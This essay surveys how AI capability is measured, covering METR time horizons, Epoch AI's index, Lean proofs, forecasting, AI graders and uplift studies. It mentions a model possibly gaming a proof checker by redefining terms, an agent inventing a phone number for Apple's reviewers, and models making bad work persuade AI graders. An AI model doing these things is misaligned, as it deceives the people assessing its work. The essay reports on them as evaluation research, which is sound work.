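METR responded with a new set of tasks, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, including tests of judgment on which models still fell short of people.

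*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

These numbers fit the earlier ones. If the horizon was 12 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared in early February and then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 45 hours when OpenAI began to release Astra in early September. The 12-hour starting point was very uncertain, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it is some evidence that the high scores of early 2026 were not only noise. The longest horizon is also at about the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year.

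Human completion times are probably as hard to measure for the new long tasks as for the old ones. Timing three professionals on each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, nearly two years for one full-time person. Some would give up or fail, and METR would have to pay more people to replace them. Estimating the times would be much cheaper, but the horizon would then be only as accurate as the estimates.

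### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index needs no human timings. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks using roughly this formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the published scores.

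Because benchmarks have some models in common, the index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model A scores 27% and model B scores 50%, so the formula puts B about 10 points above A. The second benchmark is harder, so B scores 27% on it, while a newer model C scores 50%. C is then about 10 points above B and 20 above A, and the second benchmark is about 10 points harder than the first. If no model had taken both tests, the index could not compare A with C.

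Epoch AI set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 167, the highest score so far. Epoch AI estimates recent progress at 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the starting date and the edition of the data. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from its own version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the gap is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

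The index has no meaningful zero, so Astra's score of 167 doesn't make it 11% more capable than GPT-5. How much a 10-point gain improves a model's benchmark score also depends on how difficult the benchmark is for that model. With a slope of 0.1, the gain would lift a model from 50% to 73% on one benchmark, but only from 90% to 96% on an easier one.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that to judge whether one advance was bigger than another, we would need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for warming. No measure of AI capability has this property. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so the same models make steady progress on the index and exponential progress on METR's scale. Neither description is more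 correct than the other. We can still say that the index rose faster this year than last, but whether AI ability is growing exponentially depends partly on the choice of scale.

A gain of 14 to 16 points a year would, by the five-point rule, double the horizon every 3.8 to 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule was derived from models that METR had tested.

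The index also depends on which benchmarks people build. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined several measures separately and found a speed-up in three, all mainly about programming and mathematics. These subjects are easy to check and are the ones developers train on most, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. The paper found no speed-up in WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

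### Objections to the time horizon

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Critics, including the writer Nathan Witkin and Gary Marcus, object to its artificial tasks, the small and unrepresentative group of people who set the human times, and the pass mark of 50%.

METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So the critics are right that "AI can do 12-hour tasks" is false as a general statement.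 The exponential trend is easier to defend, although most of the other fields also had tasks with checkable answers.

The complaint about the human testers concerns both who they were and how few. METR's reply is that they were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They were new to each task, however, so a horizon is closer to what a freelancer or a new employee could do in that time. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate that Naam mentions. For that person, a 12-hour task might be a little over an hour's work. (Naam's own comparison, with records from inside AI companies, finds a bigger gap still.)

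*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human completion times could matter. METR treats each time as exact and leaves out people who tried and failed. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest. If the testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

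The doubling time is so stable because a uniform error in the human times cancels out. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the line on the chart moves up without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. Suppose the times for short tasks are right but those for tasks 100 times as long are double what they should be. An apparent rise of 6.6 doublings would really be 5.6, and an apparent doubling time of 4 months would really be 4.7. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. This would make the hard tasks look too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

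A 50% success rate is a poor standard for anyone who has to rely on the work. METR replies that it also publishes the 80% horizon, and that the two have grown at very similar rates. The 50% horizon also takes fewer tasks to estimate precisely than a horizon at a success rate near 100%, which is a reason to prefer it. But the 50% and 80% horizons can still differ greatly in length. Opus 4.5's was more than ten times as long at 50% as at 80%, so the critics are right to object when someone quotes the longer figure without the success rate.

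### Why doubling times run from three to seven months

The published figures differ mainly because they cover different years and are based on different tasks. The first five rows below come from METR's comparison of its original test, TH1, with TH1.1.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days (METR rounds this to 7 months) | 3.6 times |
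| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update (Faisal) | TH2 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The starting year makes the biggest difference. Developers began to train reasoning models heavily with reinforcement learning in 2024, and horizons have grown faster since. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026 doesn't show a return to the old seven-month pace. It is longer than the 89 days in the row above, but the two figures are based on different tasks, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

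Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, because GPT-4 is near the start of the line and GPT-5 is near the end. The 131-day doubling time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, because it is based on only about a dozen models.

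Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimates rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o, in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings in 18 months. About two and a half of those doublings fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. Models are now past that range, so the doublings since then have probably required more real improvement than those of 2024.

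News reports sometimes miss these distinctions. Newsroom America, for example, gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, but it was seven.

The choice of doubling rate matters a great deal for planning. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 5.6 doublings. That would take 17 months at three months per doubling and more than three years at seven. The recent rate is the better guide for the next few months, but nobody knows which rate will hold over several years, so a plan should work at both.

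An organisation that keeps its own series can avoid some of these problems by running older models on every new set of tasks before developers withdraw the models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1, in part because some were no longer available. The organisation should also change the test software and the tasks at different times. METR changed both for TH1.1, but first ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this was probably chance, but without those runs METR could not have told how much of the change in its estimates came from the software.

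## Assessing work that has no answer key

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index both depend on tasks that somebody can mark. Most benchmarks use tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", as Understanding AI puts it. For much important work, nobody has the right answer. Sometimes the system is better at the task than its examiners, such as when it writes a proof that no living mathematician can follow. Other tasks, such as hiring, call for judgment, and competent people disagree about which answers are good.

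These situations need different methods. A panel of experienced managers can judge a hiring decision about as well as anyone can, but experts can do little to judge a proof they can't follow.

### Checking instead of solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. So an assessor can set a problem that no one has solved and still mark the answer. Such a problem also has no published solution for a model to memorise.

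Some benchmarks of this kind ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, and a program tests whether it has the right properties. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the drawbacks in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Most open problems call for a general proof, which such a program can't test. The object may also not exist, and the makers of one benchmark estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason.

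Adamczewski and Bloom ask for proofs in Lean instead. Their benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model can solve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help.

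GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes could easily be luck, but Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four. It also solved three more, but failed in at least half of its attempts at each.

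One of the three, which Erdős posed in 1931, shows how much a score can depend on the budget rule. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Astra disproved the conjecture during the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at Sol's rates, about half of what OpenAI later set. At the real prices the disproof cost $405, so Epoch AI didn't count it. If OpenAI had charged the same for both models, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68.

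The list of problems is also useful because it includes the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that developers announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, one of its researchers, Noam Brown, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many. For the Erdős set, we also know the cost. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

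The 3% score soon became a poor measure of what AI could do with these problems. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. The training data for future models may include those solutions. Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare all models on the remaining 51, but Astra's official score on those would be zero.

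### What a formal proof certifies

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic logical axioms. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

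A model could also cheat without breaking the kernel. It might prove a slightly different theorem, or redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Epoch AI therefore keeps its own copy of each statement and accepts a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it match exactly. The checker also rejects extra axioms, since a model could otherwise assume the result.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean, went through similar checks. A day after he released it, the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which turns mathematics into Lean code, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs showing that they can't accept an incorrect proof. International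 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

This is about as certain as mathematics gets, but it doesn't help anyone understand the proof. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it yet. That may change now that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. At 50 lines to a page, the proof has gone from 350,000 pages to about 1,500, which a determined team could read.

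Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had instead found solutions in published papers, and Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he didn't know about those papers. A mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that none of OpenAI's ten August results had been peer reviewed when the company announced them, although they had Lean certificates.

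In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, which is usually quick. Without one, somebody has to read the whole argument before the result can be accepted. Sending every manuscript to two or three referees would require roughly 1,400 to 2,200 reports. Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs that settle problems in its own set, but those cover a small part of the release.

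A low score on a test like this may understate a model's mathematical ability. The model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on older results that nobody has formalised. The test also supplies the question. In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it, and no proof checker can measure the ability to find one.

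### Waiting for the outcome

With a forecast, the answer key arrives later. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, asks models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have memorised the answers. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

B = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²] / N

Here fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

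An assessor can score a system's forecasts against what happens without being as good as the system, so this is one of the few methods that still work when the system is far better than people. But it takes many questions to distinguish forecasters of similar skill. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22 (lower is better). An assessor would need about 660 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

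Assessors also have to wait five years to score a five-year forecast, and by then developers will have replaced the model several times. Assessors could ask about past events instead, but those events may be in the model's training data, or the model may be able to look them up. Short-term questions avoid both problems, though skill at predicting next month's inflation may not carry over to predicting the effects of a new law.

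Decisions are harder to score than forecasts, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. An assessor can ask the model to predict what will happen, and then score those predictions.

### Expert and peer judgment

Academic journals judge work that has no answer key by sending it to referees. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, used this method to test AI. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never published. The organisers ran four AI systems on them, and thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source. Referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. They could ask for revisions and comment on novelty, which Lean can't do, but they would have to repeat the reviewing for every new system.

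Researchers who have already answered a question can also judge an AI's answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is evidence that engineering was not what held the agents back. However, two papers is a very small sample, and researchers who have answered a question one way may judge a different approach too harshly.

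METR included tasks that call for judgment in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

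These statements are compatible if METR's bar is a minimum standard that a design must exceed to be worth using, but the news account doesn't define the bar. The example is a good argument for grading on a scale, because judging the models only on whether their designs were useful would have shown no progress in a year.

In the philosophy task, a test that compares a model's scores with those of a panel of experts measures agreement with the panel, which may itself be wrong. Suppose each argument is either good or bad, and the panel is right about 80% of them. A model that is always right will agree with the panel 80% of the time, while a model that copies all the panel's judgments, including its mistakes, will agree 100% of the time and look better. So the method can show that a model has reached the experts' level, but not that it has passed it.

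An assessor can estimate how many errors expert reviewers miss by planting some in the work. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they probably catch about 60% of errors like those. If they also find 6 real errors, there are perhaps 10 in total. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which nobody can guarantee when the system is more capable than the person who planted them. The real errors may well be harder to spot, so the true total is more likely to be above 10 than below it.

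### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for assessing agents on long practical projects. An assessor gives an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live services or customers. If something irrelevant gets in the way, such as a CAPTCHA, a person deals with it. Afterwards the assessors read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

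In the group's first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which were signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing the company's review. The agent succeeded, and the app appeared in the store. It needed one avoidable intervention from a person, because it had forgotten where certain login details were.

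A pass mark would have hidden several things in the record. The agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The project cost about $1,000, but 97.5% of that was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review, and developing the app cost $25. Someone who saw only the total would badly overestimate the cost of flooding the App Store with such apps. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it.

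A single success shows that the agent can do the task with this much help, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. The method is also bad at ranking models, because luck may affect the result more than the choice of model. Another team can't repeat the test exactly, since Apple may change its forms and a later agent may find the first team's account of the project online. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations because they want early warning of what agents can do, which one success is enough to provide.

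An agent's result is harder to interpret when a person has helped. Typing in a code from a text message is harmless, but telling the agent why its program crashes may be doing most of the work for it. Assessors should record every intervention so that readers can decide which ones mattered.

Records of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of word-pieces. A person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about two and a half years to read 100 million of them. In practice, assessors have to search the record with AI and read only selected parts themselves, so they can't be sure they have seen everything important.

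### Consistency checks

Even someone who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes tell that a system is wrong. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't, the two chances add up to 115%. At least one of them must be off by 7.5 percentage points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, checked several systems for inconsistent answers. A chess program that played far better than any person gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, which is impossible. In a test on legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

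Repeating the same task is a simpler check. ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. An average score can hide this inconsistency. A system with a 75% chance of success on every run of every task will succeed in all three runs on about 42% of tasks. A system that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but is much easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

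A system can also be consistently wrong. In ShellBench, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. If each run failed independently at that rate, three runs in a row would all make this mistake about half the time. Consistency checks are good at exposing errors, but passing them is weak evidence that an answer is right. They also become less useful if developers train models to pass them, since a model can learn to repeat itself without learning anything about the subject.

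### AI graders

Expert time is expensive, so many testers have one model grade another. The original version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, relies on expert graders. Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by an AI. The tasks are the same, but scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

*Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a trade-off between grading by program and grading by AI. A program that looks for an exact answer is objective but may reject a correct one in an unexpected format. An AI grader can recognise the correct answer, but it may be biased and may give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again.

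Researchers have known about some biases in AI graders for years. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and had them choose again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only about 65% of cases. Some graders also preferred an answer that the researchers had padded with repetition. Current models are probably better, but the tests take so little effort that anyone who uses an AI grader should run them on it. Graders may also favour text that resembles their own, which is a reason to choose a grader from a different developer than the system being assessed.

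If experts grade a sample of the same work, an assessor can correct for the grader's average error:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − b) / (g − b)

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. A reported pass rate of 55% then means that about 50% of the work is good.

The correction stops working if the system gets better at making bad work look good. Suppose a new model still does good work half the time, but its bad work is persuasive enough that the grader passes 40% of it. The reported rate rises to 65%, and anyone who used the old value of b would conclude that about 64% of the work was good. The assessor therefore has to measure g and b again for each new model, using experts who can tell good work from bad. An AI grader reduces the amount of work these experts have to grade, but it can't replace their judgment on work they can't reliably assess themselves.

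An AI can help more if it has to point to specific errors. A person who would never have found a mistake on page 80 of a report can often confirm it once someone points it out. This turns part of the grading back into checking, but it doesn't help with errors the AI also misses.

### Which method for which work

Assessing most real jobs takes more than one of these methods. A research agent, for example, might write code that a program can test and also choose a research question, which evaluators can assess only by asking experts or waiting to see what results.

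| Kind of work | Method | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics that people can state in Lean | Machine-checked proof | The theorem is true as stated | Whether it is new, important or understood |
| Designing an object with testable properties | A program that tests the object | The object passes the test | Whether the test is sound |
| Research papers and proofs in ordinary language | Referees who don't know the author | Experts found no serious error | Errors beyond the experts' ability |
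| Forecasts | Scoring after the event | Accuracy on that kind of question | Accuracy on other or longer-term questions |
| Strategy, hiring and choice of research | Expert grades on a scale, then scored predictions | The work meets the experts' standard | Whether another decision would have turned out better |
| Long practical projects | Open-world evaluation | The system can do it, with the recorded help | How often it would succeed |
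| Large amounts of routine writing | AI grader, with experts grading a sample | Average quality, within the grader's measured error | Faults that graders and experts both miss |
| Judgments that no expert can check | Consistency checks | No contradictions in the cases tested | Whether the answers are right |

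## Comparing test results with real use

A system can score well on a sound test and still make little difference to the people who use it. Test tasks have clear instructions and a definite end. Requests at work are often vague and may depend on what a colleague did last week, and somebody else has to accept the result.

METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix real issues in open-source software. In 38% of attempts, its code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found that none could be merged as it stood. The model dates from February 2025 and newer ones would do better, but code that passes the tests can still be unacceptable to a maintainer.

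Open-ended work adds the problem of deciding what to do next. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong with the two agent-written papers that the original researchers rejected in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for running models unspent. (The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.)

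Real use can also go better than a test, because a person can correct the system halfway through. To find out what happens in practice, assessors need evidence about people using AI.

### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift study compares how people perform with and without AI help. The best kind is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might all choose the AI, and nobody could tell whether the AI or their motivation had caused any difference in performance.

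Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to study whether AI could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so the course couldn't explain any difference between them.

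Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not. The main analysis also counts as failures the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if the AI affected who gave up.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, that interval would put the true rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%.

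Someone might have thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the success rate or leave it unchanged. After seeing four successes with AI and five without, they should still give doubling about a 30% chance.

The trial was inconclusive because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

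Measuring partial progress gets more information from the same people. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this amounts to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues fitted this model after seeing the results, which is a reason for caution. Still, a modest benefit seems most likely for these AI models and these users.

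Experts and superforecasters had expected more, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One possible reason for the low rate with AI is that novices, unlike the experts who write the questions in biology benchmarks, may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Another is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

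Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about fourfold in that time. The participants mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The trial is a good template for a new one, but it can't show how much GPT-6 Astra would help a novice.

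### More code, and fewer people reading it

Workplace records cover more people over a longer period than most trials, but the people in them usually choose when to start using AI.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year using AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

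To estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't started yet, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They may be right, but AI's share of the doubling remains uncertain.

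He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests in general. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures what the additional code was worth.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up as the number of pull requests roughly tripled. The share reviewed by another person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no other person had reviewed grew about ninefold. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring about sudden failures but less so about whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years.

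Other organisations may see a similar decline in human review, though the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after an adjustment for who contributed the changes. The gap may therefore reflect the habits of people who use AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

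The company that He and colleagues studied gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so most firms should expect smaller gains. Even there, the gain in program code from before 2022 was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. In other studies that He and colleagues cite, AI made people 21% to 56% faster at isolated programming tasks but made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

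Counts of code and finished products can differ a lot, because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If it is a third of the work, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 78% of the original time and a firm can make about 29% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the firm could make only 50% more. Some of the additional code may also go into unreleased experiments or larger releases.

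### Task records from OpenAI and Google

Unlike outsiders, AI developers have records of what their own researchers asked agents to do and how it turned out. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

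These percentages depend on several judgments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. Outsiders can't check how often the classifier is right. The difficulty of a task was an estimate of how long a person would need, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI revised its method for the November report.

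The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If those were the only two kinds and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Changes in the mix could also hide improvement, since people tend to give a better agent harder work.

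An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. With a 46% chance of success on a three-hour task, a researcher who spends 15 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work saves 68 minutes on average, but one who spends an hour and a half loses seven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, so the saving may be smaller than the success rate suggests.

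OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents anyway. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey of 101 staff in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the survey is better evidence of enthusiasm than of how much work the agents save.

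### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from records like these that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents are 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Benchmarks put those task lengths at roughly nine hours and six hours respectively, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap is widening.

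Naam gets the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The conversion can't explain all of it, because METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, and even that is 15 times OpenAI's figure and about 27 times Google's.

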